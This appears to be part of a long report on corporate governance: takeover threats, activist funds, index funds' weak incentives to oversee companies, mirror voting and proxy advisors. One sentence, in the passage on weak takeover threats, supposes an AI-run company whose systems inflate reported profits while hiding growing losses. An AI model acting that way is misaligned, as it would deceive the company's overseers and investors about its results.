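The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Among the studies Baker cites, one finds that takeover defences go with higher company value at the time of going public, one finds that staggered boards go with lower value, and a third finds no sign that they reduce it. Market value is only a rough guide to whether managers are investing for the long term. But on investment itself, Bertrand and Mullainathan find that companies protected from takeovers put less money into new plants.

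### Activist hedge funds

An activist hedge fund can campaign for changes at a company without buying all of it. In the example above, a 5% stake costs $250 million at the market price. If the campaign lifts the shares from $50 to $60, the fund gains $50 million, less perhaps $10 million in costs. The share price has to rise 4% to cover those costs, compared with 44% for the takeover. A 5% stake is also below the thresholds of Section 203 and most pills.

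An activist with 5% of the shares needs other shareholders' votes to win an election. Suppose the Big Three cast 25% of the votes, roughly their share at S&P 500 companies. The activist then needs 64% of the remaining votes if they side with management, but only 29% with their support. Index funds would also gain from a higher share price but, as Gilson and Gordon argued, are unlikely to lead such a campaign themselves.

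The threat of a contest usually produces a settlement. Marchis-Mouren and Lapore found that only six of the 98 campaigns that concluded in 2026 went to a shareholder vote, and that activists gained 57 of their 58 board seats through settlements. Governance Intelligence (2026), using another database, reports that 84 of 85 US seats came through settlements. Both counts leave only one seat won in a contested vote, which is hard to reconcile with Boardroom Alpha's report that activists won at both WEX and Ingles.

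Lazard's *Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) counted a record 184 new activist campaigns worldwide in the first half of 2026. Elliott, the most active fund, ran 18 campaigns in 2025 and won 17 board seats, according to The Star's *Activist investors set new campaigns record* (2026). Two of those seats were at the oil refiner Phillips 66. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Review of Shareholder Activism* (2026) reports that a record 32 US chief executives resigned within a year of a campaign, though some would probably have left anyway.

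Totals for the board seats activists win depend on what is counted. ION Analytics, which covers the deals business, quotes a Lazard banker's figure of 98 US seats in 2025, up 28%. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2025 Activism Retrospective* (2026) counts campaigns that won at least one seat at a Russell 3000 company, and these fell by 26% to 36. It also found that more than half of all campaigns involved a merger, sale or break-up. Activists therefore often act as brokers in the takeover market Manne described, persuading a board to sell when a hostile bidder would have faced a poison pill.

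Researchers also disagree about the results of activism. Baker cites a 2008 study that found higher company value and better operating performance after hedge fund campaigns, and a 2019 study that found no relation between activism and value.

### Where the threat is weakest

Very large companies are hard to buy. At a 40% premium, a company worth $1 trillion would cost $1.4 trillion. All the mergers and acquisitions announced worldwide in the first half of 2026 totaled $3.16 trillion, and only six were worth $50 billion or more, according to ION Analytics' *Gigadeals drive record first half M&A volume* (2026). Governments can also block takeovers. In 2017, Broadcom bid roughly $117 billion for the chip maker Qualcomm. Qualcomm's board rejected the bid, and Broadcom planned to nominate 11 directors to replace the whole board, as Jenner & Block recount. President Trump then blocked the deal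 on national security grounds.

Activists can target somewhat larger companies, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Activism Approaching the 2026 Midpoint* (2026) reports that they are turning to bigger targets and to technology. But the nearly $20 billion that Elliott put into all its campaigns in 2025 would buy only about 2% of a trillion-dollar company.

At a controlled company, the founder can refuse any bid and outvote any activist. An activist won a board seat at Ingles, a controlled company, but one seat is not enough to replace the managers.

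The third weakness is Manne's premise that the share price reflects how well managers perform. Suppose a company trades at $80 because nobody outside knows of a fault that makes it worth $50. A bidder would have to pay about $112 a share, including a 40% premium, and could not tell from the price that anything was wrong. The managers are therefore safest from a takeover while the fault is growing. An AI-run company could be in this position if its systems raised reported profits while building up losses, since a hostile bidder sees little beyond the public accounts.

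Short sellers have a better reason to look for such faults. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit when bad news lowers the price. Governance Intelligence reports 63 public short campaigns by activists in the United States in the first half of 2026. Short sellers still have to find the fault from outside the company.

### Why an index fund cannot punish managers by selling

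Shareholders who dislike a company's managers can also sell their shares. If enough of them do, the price falls. This cuts the value of the managers' own shares, makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new ones, and makes the company cheaper to take over.

An index fund gives up the option of selling because it promises savers the return of a published list of companies. If it sold a company that stayed on the list, its return would drift away from the index. A falling price doesn't lead it to sell either. Suppose a $10 billion fund has $100 million, or 1%, in a company whose shares drop by 20%. The holding is now worth $80 million, and the company's weight in the index has fallen to match, so the fund keeps every share. It sells the whole holding only when the company leaves the index.

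An index fund also sells shares when savers withdraw money, but it sells some of every holding. A saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund, including $17 in Vertiv, cannot withdraw only the $17. An asset manager can sell a company's shares from its actively managed funds, but its index funds have to keep theirs.

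## Do index funds have reason to watch the companies they own?

An index fund can't punish a company's bad management by selling its shares, so the fund's manager can only vote and talk to the company. Doing either well takes staff, and the asset manager pays them. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index managers spend too little on stewardship and defer too much to company management because they keep little of any gain that results from their work.

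### What the manager earns from a better company

Suppose a manager's index funds hold 8% of a company worth $20 billion and charge savers 0.04% a year. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy (2026), in *Mirror Voting*, put the fees of large index funds at 0.03% to 0.05%.

1. The holding is worth $1.6 billion and brings in $640,000 a year in fees.
2. Better oversight raises the company's value by 1%, or $200 million.
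3. The holding gains $16 million, which belongs to the savers.
4. The manager's fee rises by 0.04% of $16 million, or $6,400 a year.

If the improvement cost $1 million, savers would gladly pay for it, but the manager would need more than 150 years to earn the money back.

The manager also can't be sure that research on a company will turn up anything. *Optional Shareholder Voting* (Iliev and Lowry, 2026) models an investor deciding whether to research a vote. The investor holds a stake *S*, expects to find a problem with probability *p*, and expects a vote against management to raise the company's value by a proportion *v*. Research pays if *v* × *S* × *p* exceeds its cost. This investor keeps the whole gain, but a fund manager keeps only the fee, so the manager's expected gain is *v* × *S* × *p* multiplied by the fee rate. If research finds a problem one time in ten, and fixing it adds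 1% to the company's value, the expected gain on the $1.6 billion holding is $1.6 million for savers and $640 a year for the manager, which doesn't cover a day of a good analyst's time.

Competition makes the problem worse. Gilson and Gordon pointed out that rival funds share in any improvement. BlackRock also can't raise its fee to cover the cost, because savers choose index funds largely on price.

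### How thinly the Big Three spread their staff

Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Hirst gave early staff numbers in *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors* (2017). Most companies hold one meeting a year, so the number of companies roughly matches the number of meetings each team had to vote at.

| Manager | Stewardship staff | Companies held worldwide | Companies per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 24 | 14,000 | about 580 |
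| Vanguard | 15 | 13,000 | about 870 |
| State Street | fewer than 10 | 9,000 | more than 900 |

The teams have grown since. Bebchuk and Hirst counted 45, 21 and 12 people two years later, and Hu and colleagues put BlackRock's team at about 70. Even with 70 people, each would have about 200 companies to cover. In its latest reporting year, Vanguard's team talked to only about one in ten of the companies where it voted.

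Hu and colleagues, drawing on Bebchuk and Hirst, report that BlackRock spends fewer than four working days and $5,000 a year on a company for every $1 billion it has invested there, and that Vanguard and State Street spend about half as much. All three spend less than 0.2% of their fee income on stewardship. At BlackRock's rate, the $1.6 billion holding would get about six days and $8,000 a year.

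That is already more than the $6,400 a year that a 1% improvement would bring in, so BlackRock may be spending at least as much as is in its own interest. Bebchuk and Hirst object to the gap between the spending that suits the manager and the spending that would suit savers, who stand to gain $16 million.

They also point to a conflict of interest. Asset managers sell services to the companies whose shares they vote, such as running employee retirement plans, and they could lose that business by voting against a chief executive's pay.

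### Scale, information and competition for savers

Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock replied in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that critics compare index managers with an ideal owner who doesn't exist. The useful comparison is with the other shareholders who would decide the vote if index funds did not. Suppose an actively managed fund owns 0.5% of the same $20 billion company and charges a fee of 0.6%. A 1% rise in the share price adds $1 million to its holding and $6,000 a year to its manager's fees, almost the same as the index manager gets. But the index manager has 16 times as many votes, which gives it a far better chance of changing the result. Someone who owns $20,000 of the shares directly keeps the whole $200 gain from the same rise, but has almost no chance of deciding the vote.

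Kahan and Rock also argue that a large manager can use the same knowledge many times. Once a stewardship team has worked out whether staggered boards harm shareholders, it can apply the answer at thousands of meetings. Suppose the manager holds $3 trillion of US shares at the same 0.04% fee, and a sound general policy raises their value by 0.1%. Savers gain $3 billion and the manager gains $1.2 million a year, enough to employ several people. The argument is strongest for rules that suit most companies. It is much weaker for a question about one company, such as whether its chief executive is any good, because the answer can't be reused.

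The evidence on how an investor's size affects its voting is mixed. Iliev and Lowry studied pay votes at 7,021 meetings between 2023 and 2025 and compared mutual funds, which have to vote, with other institutions such as hedge funds and private wealth managers, which mostly don't. Among the other institutions, larger ones opposed management more often, as expected if size makes research cheaper. Among mutual fund managers, larger ones supported management more. Iliev and Lowry think large fund managers value access to executives, either to press for changes in private or to protect business ties, but votes alone can't show which motive applies. Their mutual fund group also includes both index and active funds.

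Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon offered a different reply in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019). Index funds compete with active funds as well as with each other. If active managers get better returns by avoiding badly run companies, savers will leave index funds. Index managers can't avoid those companies, so they have a reason to improve them. Since they know little about each business, they will concentrate on governance practices that apply to all of them.

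This gives index managers a motive that the fee arithmetic leaves out, but probably a weak one at any single company. If the company makes up 0.03% of the index, a 1% rise in its share price adds three cents to a saver's $10,000. An active fund misses that gain if it holds none of the company and shares in it otherwise, but no saver will change funds over three cents. The motive is stronger when a practice affects hundreds of companies at once, which is another reason to favour general policies.

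Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen tried to measure these incentives in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (2022). They estimated that in 2017 the average institution gained $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose 1% in value. The figure was $19,600 for holdings in small companies and $307,600 for large ones. Each figure includes the extra fee on the existing holding and the fees on new money that savers invest after good performance.

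These sums are large enough to pay for real research. But the average covers institutions of every kind, many of which charge much higher fees than index funds do. The part that comes from attracting new money should also be small for an index fund, because rivals tracking the same index earn the same return. So the Lewellens' estimates are good evidence that institutions in general have some reason to care, but weaker evidence that the Big Three's index funds do.

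### Do they vote like watchful owners?

Bebchuk and Hirst compared votes on executive pay from 2012 to 2018. According to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020), the Big Three voted against pay packages less than half as often as the largest active managers, and closer to a third. Bebchuk added that the Big Three give little attention to whether a company is doing badly unless an activist hedge fund is campaigning.

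A yes vote doesn't prove deference, though, because the stewardship team may agree with the board, or the board may have changed the pay plan after a private talk. Barry, Pinnington and Zhao modelled how large US mutual funds vote when they take other shareholders' likely votes into account, and found that a fund's recorded support for management can differ considerably from what it actually wants.

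Studies of what happens to the companies avoid part of this problem, and the two best known disagree. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), by Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, uses the cutoff between two stock indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest US companies by market value, and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. Each index gives bigger companies more weight, so the company ranked 1,001st makes up a much larger share of its index than the company ranked 1,000th does of its own. Funds that track the indexes therefore own noticeably more of the 1,001st company. The two companies are about the same size, so a difference in governance between them can be attributed to the index funds.

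Using data from 1998 to 2006, Appel and colleagues found that companies with more passive ownership had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. Their shareholders gave less support to management proposals and more to governance proposals, and the companies performed better in the long run.

Davidson Heath, Daniele Macciocchi, Roni Michaely and Matthew Ringgenberg found, by contrast, in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022) that index funds were less likely than active funds to oppose management on contentious items. They found no sign that index funds made up for this by talking to companies effectively. They also compared companies that moved between the two Russell indexes with similar companies that could have moved but did not. Where index funds' ownership rose, boards became less independent and pay was less closely tied to performance. Ringgenberg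 told IR Impact, in *US passives don't tackle contentious management issues, reveals research* (2019), that the growth of index funds was giving management more control.

Some of the disagreement may come from timing. Index funds were much smaller before 2006, and removing poison pills was a general reform that a small team could support at every company. It may also matter whose shares the index funds replaced. Oversight could improve if they bought from scattered individuals who never voted, but get worse if they bought from attentive active funds. The findings on board independence, however, directly conflict. Heath and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because it follows companies as their index membership changes. The earlier comparison is more fragile because Russell sorts companies by total market value but weights them by the shares that trade freely, so a company may have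 a low weight in the Russell 1000 because insiders hold much of its stock.

The Big Three are far from the most critical voters, though they aren't the most compliant in every comparison. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* found that over three years, eight European managers opposed management more often than any of the US groups it studied, including the Big Three. European managers can also run index funds on low fees, so fees alone don't explain how managers vote.

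### What their support is worth to management

Suppose the Big Three hold 22% of a company's shares and shareholders vote 80% of all shares. If the three vote everything they hold, they cast 22 of every 80 votes, or 27.5%.

If the three back management, a challenger needs 50 of those 72.5 points, or about 69% of everyone else's votes, compared with 31% if they back the challenger. At a turnout of 70%, their share of the votes cast rises to 31.4%, and a challenger without their support needs 73% of the rest.

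These figures assume that the three vote alike, and they matter only when the result is close. Hu and colleagues estimated that if index funds had followed management on every item from 2005 to 2025, 1,439 results out of 644,954 would have changed, about one in 450. Most items are too lopsided for index funds to affect the result, so their deference matters only in the few votes where other shareholders are seriously divided. However, a board that expects their support may never face a contest.

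### What if index funds copied everyone else?

Some reformers would take voting decisions away from index managers by requiring mirror voting, in which a fund votes its shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. The INDEX Act, a bill reintroduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require this of the largest managers unless savers gave other instructions.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea on more than 600,000 agenda items at US companies from 2005 to 2025. They estimated how the index funds had voted their shares, removed those votes, recast them under a new rule, and checked whether each item still passed.

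| Rule for index funds | Results that change | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror other shareholders | 12 | 0.002% |
| Follow management | 1,439 | 0.22% |
| Abstain | 1,996 | 0.31% |
| Follow Glass Lewis | 2,346 | 0.46% |
| Follow ISS | 2,890 | 0.51% |

The method behind the figure of 12 assumes that index funds vote like other shareholders, so the figure can't show that they do. Instead of using the funds' actual votes, Hu and colleagues assigned them the same split as the overall result on each item. Suppose shareholders cast 10 million votes, 55% of them in favour, and index funds hold 3 million of those votes. The method gives the funds 1.65 million votes for and 1.35 million against, which leaves the other shareholders at 55% in favour as well. Having the funds mirror the other shareholders therefore leaves the funds' votes unchanged.

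Hu and colleagues give their own example of what the recount can miss. In it, index funds vote 90% in favour of a director, other shareholders vote 40% in favour, and the director wins with 55% overall. The director would lose under true mirror voting, but the recount would record no change because it assumes the funds voted 55% in favour. The 12 changes it did find came from reassigning index funds' estimated abstentions, and there were none when the researchers required the funds to vote on everything. Mutual funds have had to publish their votes since 2003, so a test with real votes is possible and would be much more informative.

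In another abstract of the paper, Hu and colleagues estimate more loosely that mirror voting would have changed fewer than half a percent of outcomes, and possibly far fewer depending on the method. Half a percent would be about 3,200 items. In an earlier white paper sent to the SEC, *Empirical Study of "Mirror Voting"*, Partnoy and Bishop said mirror voting would also help align the incentives of managers and shareholders. A recount of old votes can't establish that, because people would behave differently under the new rule. Lund and Talley (2026) study those changes in *House of Mirrors*. A hedge fund, for instance, would know that each vote it won would also bring it some index fund votes.

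Low turnout makes this effect stronger. *Mirroring the Market* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes a hypothetical company with 100 shares, half of them in an index fund, where only one active shareholder votes, casting one share in favour. If the fund copies that vote, the proposal has 51 votes, so one shareholder has decided the outcome.

Index funds could also stop voting altogether, but then some meetings might lack a quorum, the minimum share of votes that must be represented for a meeting to be valid. Delaware sets this at a majority unless the company's bylaws lower it, to no less than a third. If 70% of shares normally take part and index funds hold 25%, their absence leaves 45%, which is too few for a majority quorum but enough for the one-third minimum.

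Hu and colleagues found that 10.1% of items would have been at meetings without a quorum under companies' own bylaws, compared with 3.8% if every company set its quorum at one third and 10.9% if every company required a majority. They say most public companies have adopted the one-third minimum, but the 10.1% figure is close to the majority result, which suggests that most have not.

A September 2026 working paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network, gives a lower estimate: about 3% of meetings would miss quorum if index funds did not vote. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC cited the paper in guidance that lets managers stop voting if their clients give informed consent. The two estimates may differ because they assume different quorum rules. The risk comes from funds that send in no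 ballot, since a fund that formally abstains still counts towards the quorum.

### Legal and political pressure to stay passive

Index managers now have legal reasons not to press companies harder, even if they want to. US law requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it. An investor who may try to influence control must file Schedule 13D within five business days and disclose its plans, while a passive investor can file the much shorter Schedule 13G. The Big Three own more than 5% of many companies, so having to file Schedule 13D would be expensive and would make their private talks with those companies public.

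In February 2025 the SEC's staff narrowed what a 13G filer can safely do. A manager can still explain its views to a company and how they inform its votes. But it may lose the right to file the short form if it exerts pressure, for example by suggesting that it will oppose a director unless the company drops its staggered board or changes its pay plan. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

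The manager keeps its vote but has to be careful about using it as a threat, which is the least expensive way to change a company. A board can often guess from a published policy what will lose it support, but this is harder when the objection is specific to that company.

Index managers also face antitrust risk. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which all own shares in competing coal producers. The states allege that the managers used those holdings, along with climate initiatives they had joined, to press the producers to cut output, and that this raised prices. The managers deny it, and in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. US antitrust law exempts shares that an investor buys solely for investment and doesn't use to reduce competition, so the more an index manager asks of companies, the harder it becomes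 to rely on the exemption.

Mondaq's *SEC IM director shares views on proxy voting* reports that Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees asset managers, suggested that index managers consider whether voting on fundamental corporate matters fits a mandate to copy an index. Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia, calls the Big Three's position an "impossible choice" in ECGI's *GCGC Report 2026* (2026), because some critics say they do too little stewardship and others say they do too much on environmental and social issues. Letting savers choose a voting policy is one way out of this position.

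Index fund managers can also split their stewardship teams. BlackRock has had a separate team for its active funds since January 2025, and Vanguard followed a year later. Vanguard's stake of about 10% in Abbott Laboratories is now divided into stakes of roughly 7.4% and 2.6%. If the two teams decide independently, reporting rules can let them count their holdings separately, which puts the smaller stake below the 5% reporting threshold.

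Splitting stewardship between teams also makes research harder to justify from fees, because each team spreads the cost over fewer shares. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026), written by advisers who help companies win shareholder votes, describes a broader break-up of voting blocs that companies used to be able to predict. At Vanguard the break-up is mostly potential so far, because the two teams' policies barely differ.

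## How much do proxy advisors decide?

An asset manager that would earn an extra $640 a year from researching a vote has good reason to buy the research instead. A proxy advisor can analyse a company's ballot once and sell the result to hundreds of investors. ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the US market, according to both the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14366* (2025) and the Justice Department. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, owns most of ISS, and Canadian investors own Glass Lewis.

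How much the two firms decide depends on how closely their clients follow them, and on what the clients would have done without advice.

### From a published rule to a completed ballot

1. Each autumn the advisor publishes guidelines for the next year's meetings. EIN Presswire's *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* describes how Glass Lewis now judges executive pay against performance. It runs up to six tests and combines them into a score from 0 to 100, where it used to give a grade from A to F.
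2. The company files its proxy statement. The advisor's staff and software extract the facts that the guidelines need, such as each director's attendance, other board seats and pay.
3. The advisor applies its rules. Some are nearly mechanical. ISS generally opposes a director who attended less than 75% of meetings without a good excuse, and Jay Hoag of Netflix fell below that line. Others need judgement, such as whether a one-off award to a chief executive was justified.
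4. About two weeks before the meeting, clients receive a report with a recommendation on every item.
5. The voting platform fills in each client's ballot to match the recommendations. The client can change any vote before the deadline. If the client has switched on automatic submission and nobody steps in, the platform sends the ballot as it stands.

The benchmark policy is the advisor's standard set of voting rules, while a custom policy is one it applies for a single client. Suppose the benchmark is to vote against directors who sit on more than five boards, and a pension fund's custom policy sets the limit at four. A director with five seats gets a yes under the benchmark and a no on the pension fund's ballot, although nobody at the fund has looked at that director.

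Custom policies are common. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) used internal data from Glass Lewis and found that about 80% of funds had a custom policy. The custom recommendations differed from the benchmark on more than 20% of ballots, and more often when a ballot included environmental, social or governance proposals. A ballot lists every item at a meeting, so the share of individual items that differed may be much smaller. ISS's general counsel said that about 86% of the shares its clients voted through it in 2022 were linked to custom policies. ISS benefits from appearing to carry out its clients' wishes, but its figure is close to the independent estimate for Glass Lewis.

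### How many votes a recommendation moves

*Shareholder Votes and Proxy Advisors* (2013), by Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and David Oesch, covers the first season of mandatory US shareholder votes on executive pay, in 2011. The share of votes against a pay plan was 24.7 percentage points higher when ISS gave a negative recommendation and 12.9 points higher when Glass Lewis did.

A correlation of this kind can overstate the advisor's influence. When pay rises while the share price falls, ISS is likely to object, but many shareholders would have objected anyway. ISS also surveys investors before it revises its guidelines, so its rules partly follow its clients' opinions. Stephen Choi, Jill Fisch and Marcel Kahan tried to remove these effects in *The Power of Proxy Advisors* (2010) by controlling for facts about the company and the director that investors care about. They estimated that an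 ISS recommendation shifted 6% to 10% of the votes in uncontested director elections, far less than popular accounts claimed.

Statistical controls only remove the influences that researchers think of and can measure. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen, avoids this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's screening. In 2010 and 2011, ISS compared companies' shareholder returns with the median for their industry. It looked more closely at pay in companies below the cutoff, which made a negative recommendation more likely. Companies just below the cutoff are otherwise almost identical to those just above it, so a sudden drop in support at the cutoff should come from the recommendation.

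The calculation divides the difference in average support by the difference in the share of companies that get a negative recommendation. Suppose 10% of companies just above the cutoff get one and 30% of those just below do, and average support is 5 points lower just below. Then 20 extra negative recommendations per 100 companies lowered average support by 5 points, so each one lowered support at its company by 25 points. Malenko and Shen's actual estimate was also 25 points.

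This is the best evidence that recommendations themselves move votes. The estimate is close to the correlation that Ertimur and colleagues found, which suggests that shareholders' own opinions did not inflate their figure for pay votes by much. Investors may rely on advisors more for pay than for directors, because pay plans are long, technical and hard to compare. But the result covers only companies near the cutoff, in two early seasons before the largest managers built up their stewardship teams.

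A 25-point drop in support rarely defeats management. A pay plan that would have won 92%, the 2026 average, would still pass with 67%. But ISS examines how a board has responded when support for pay falls below 70%, and Glass Lewis does so when at least 20% of votes go against the plan. If the board does too little, they may recommend votes against its directors the following year.

Boards can also change their plans before the vote. *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal, 2015) found that many companies changed executive pay to fit the advisors' policies before the first say-on-pay votes. Share prices fell slightly on average when companies made these changes, which suggests investors thought the changes made the companies worse. Voting records don't capture this influence, because a company that has already changed its plan wins its vote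 easily.

### Robo-voting

Robo-voting means automatically following an advisor's recommendation or a preset rule without reviewing the item being voted on. Most estimates of robo-voting measure how often an investor votes the way an advisor recommends. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?* (2015) that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS. In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), the American Council for Capital Formation, a business-backed think tank, named 175 asset managers, with more than $5 trillion in combined assets, that had voted with ISS at least 95% of the time.

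High agreement with a proxy advisor is weak evidence of robo-voting, because most ballot items are routine and advisors support management on most of them. If ISS recommends a yes on 93 items in 100, an investor who always votes yes without reading anything from ISS will match it 93% of the time, and a careful investor could match it just as often.

Measuring how often funds agree with a proxy advisor can also miss robo-voting. The Glass Lewis data show whether each ballot was submitted automatically or manually. On automatic ballots, funds without a custom policy mostly followed the benchmark, while funds with one often departed from it, by up to 50% on environmental, social and governance proposals. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers have usually taken such departures as a sign that a fund did its own research, but the fund may have written a rule months earlier and applied it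 without looking at the proposal.

The SEC's investment management director, Brian Daly, made a similar assumption in January 2026 when he warned against voting records that closely mirror an advisor's standard policy on non-routine matters, according to Mondaq's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*. A fund could avoid such a record without reviewing any item, by having its votes submitted automatically under a custom policy.

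Funds pay more attention when a vote matters more. They were much more likely to submit a ballot by hand when it included a proxy contest or when an advisor had recommended a vote against management. The increase was larger among funds with custom policies, which fits the idea that rules for routine items free up staff for difficult ones. But submitting a ballot by hand is only a rough sign of attention, since it can take a few seconds.

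### How shared advice can make a vote worse

Investors as a group can lose from proxy advice even when each one gains by buying it. *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Andrey Malenko and Nadya Malenko, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model in which shareholders vote on a proposal without knowing whether it will raise the company's value. Each shareholder can pay to research the proposal, buy the advisor's recommendation or vote without information.

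In a simplified example, five investors have one vote each, and an investor who does the research judges the proposal correctly 65% of the time. If all five research it separately, they make different mistakes, and the majority is right about 76% of the time. An advisor then offers advice that is right 70% of the time and costs less than doing the research, so each investor has a reason to buy it. But if all five follow the advice, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

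In this example, advice improves the result only if the advisor is right more than 76% of the time. The example assumes that investors would otherwise do the research, and many wouldn't. If all five would have voted at random, even a mediocre advisor helps. Index funds' low fees leave little money for research, so random voting may be the more realistic comparison for most ballot items.

In Malenko and Malenko's full model, some investors buy advice while others do research or stay uninformed, and the advisor sets its fee to maximize profit. Investors rely too much on an advisor with poor information, while an advisor with very good information may have too few clients because it keeps its price high. Some popular remedies can therefore backfire. Reducing an advisor's market power would lower its fee, but if its information is poor, more investors would then buy advice instead of doing their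 own research.

Two clients of the same proxy advisor may get opposite recommendations on one item if they use custom voting policies. But these policies remove only some of the errors that clients share. A client that sets its own limit on how many board seats a director can hold still relies on the advisor's count of those seats, so a mistake in the count reaches every client who uses it.

### Selling services to the companies it judges

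ISS advises investors on how to vote on a company's pay plan. Its subsidiary ISS-Corporate also sells companies advice on pay and governance. Companies may feel they have to buy this advice to get a good recommendation, and ISS could be lenient with those that do. It could also make its tests complicated enough that companies need help with them.

ISS replies that it keeps the two businesses apart. Its research staff aren't supposed to know which companies buy from the subsidiary, it tells companies that a purchase won't affect a recommendation, and investors can ask which companies are customers. This separation deals with favours for particular customers, but not with the firm's overall interest in strict tests, which its managers can see without knowing any customer's name. Glass Lewis has long contrasted itself with ISS by saying that it does not sell consulting to the companies it covers.

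In *Outsourcing Corporate Governance* (2018), Tao Li found that when a new proxy advisor began to compete with an established one, the established advisor became less favourable to management. This fits the idea that it had been biased towards management, though competition might also have made its analysts work harder.

An ISS employee has also had a conflict of interest. The SEC (2013) charged ISS with failing to protect clients' confidential votes after the employee told a proxy solicitor, a firm that companies hire to win votes, how more than 100 clients were voting. The solicitor had given the employee meals and expensive tickets.

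### The legal campaign against the advisors

Companies have long complained that advisors are too hard on them. In 2020 the SEC classified voting advice as "solicitation", meaning asking shareholders for their votes, which brought advisors under its rules for proxy campaigns. The SEC withdrew most of the detailed requirements in 2022, but ISS also challenged the classification itself. On 1 July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3–0 for ISS, in an opinion by Judge Henderson (2025). The law firm Paul Hastings explains that an advisor gives recommendations because clients request them, whereas a director who asks shareholders for their votes wants a particular result. The ruling upheld a final judgment, so it stands unless the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

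The government then looked for other powers. In November 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation of both firms, and Florida sued them, claiming that they had agreed to push the same diversity and environmental policies by threatening directors with negative recommendations. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14366. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Focused On Proxy Advisors* lists the order's instructions to the SEC, which include deciding whether advisors must register as investment advisers (ISS already had) and whether investors who follow the same advisor form a "group". Members of a group add their shares together for the 5% reporting threshold, so treating these investors as a group could make it risky for a large asset manager to use an advisor's benchmark. The order also led the Labor Department to say that advisors may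 owe fiduciary duties to pension plans.

On 5 August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it had no current intention of challenging ISS under antitrust law. The letter had assumed that ISS would not advise on companies' operations, but the department said ISS now did so and also sold consulting, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance For Proxy Advisory Industry*. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal is not a finding that ISS broke the law. The department also said that voting on an advisor's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns.

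In March 2026, SEC examiners asked ISS for its recommendations and its clients' votes. ISS did not hand over everything, and the agency issued a subpoena in July and went to court on 4 September. Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026) reports that the SEC wanted to know whether "a particular political or policy aim" shaped the advice at clients' expense. In *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026), ISS STOXX objected to handing over millions of lines of data about how clients had voted. On 24 November a federal judge ordered ISS to produce the votes and the clients' names. *SEC Can Get Proxy Adviser's Client Voting Data, Judge Says* (Perera, 2026) reports the judge's view that the First Amendment does not protect ISS's client relationships. The order does not decide whether ISS did anything wrong,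 and the SEC (2026) said when it filed the case that it had not concluded that anyone had violated the law.

States went further and regulated the advice itself. Kansas imposes extra duties on proxy advisors only when they recommend voting against management. The advisor must then send the company's board a written financial analysis of the proposal. If it has no such analysis, it must say so to its clients and the board, and on its website's home page. Judge Holly Teeter found that the law probably violated free speech because the burden depended on which side the advisor took (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Kansas Proxy Advisory Transparency Act Likely Violates First Amendment*, 2026). She rejected Kansas's argument that the advice was commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely, because the recommendations don't advertise a product but "are the product".

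| State law | What the courts have done |
|---|---|
| Texas, SB 2337 | Preliminary injunction on 29 August 2025; the state dropped its appeal that November |
| Kansas, SB 375 | Preliminary injunction in June 2026 |
| Indiana, HB 1273 | Preliminary injunction in June 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Preliminary injunction on 31 October 2026 |
| Kentucky | Investor groups sued in November 2026 |

A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) gives most of these dates. The Climate Litigation Database's *Glass, Lewis & Co. v. Paxton* records the end of the Texas appeal, and Kentucky Lantern's *Investment groups challenge Kentucky law aimed at ‘ideological’ investing* (2026) reports the newest suit. A preliminary injunction means a judge thinks the challenger will probably win. It stops enforcement until a full decision, and the state can still win. An injunction can also be narrow. Cooley's *Court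 Issues Preliminary Injunction for the Texas Proxy Advisor Law* notes that the Texas order binds only the attorney general and protects only ISS and Glass Lewis, so private parties could still sue and a smaller advisor would have to obey the law.

Texas has also sued ISS under its older law against deceptive business practices and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues World's Largest Proxy Advisory Firm*, the Texas Attorney General alleges that ISS passes off political advocacy as financial advice. Missouri made similar allegations in November 2026, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Hanaway sues ISS, claims it's secretly pushing ESG agenda*.

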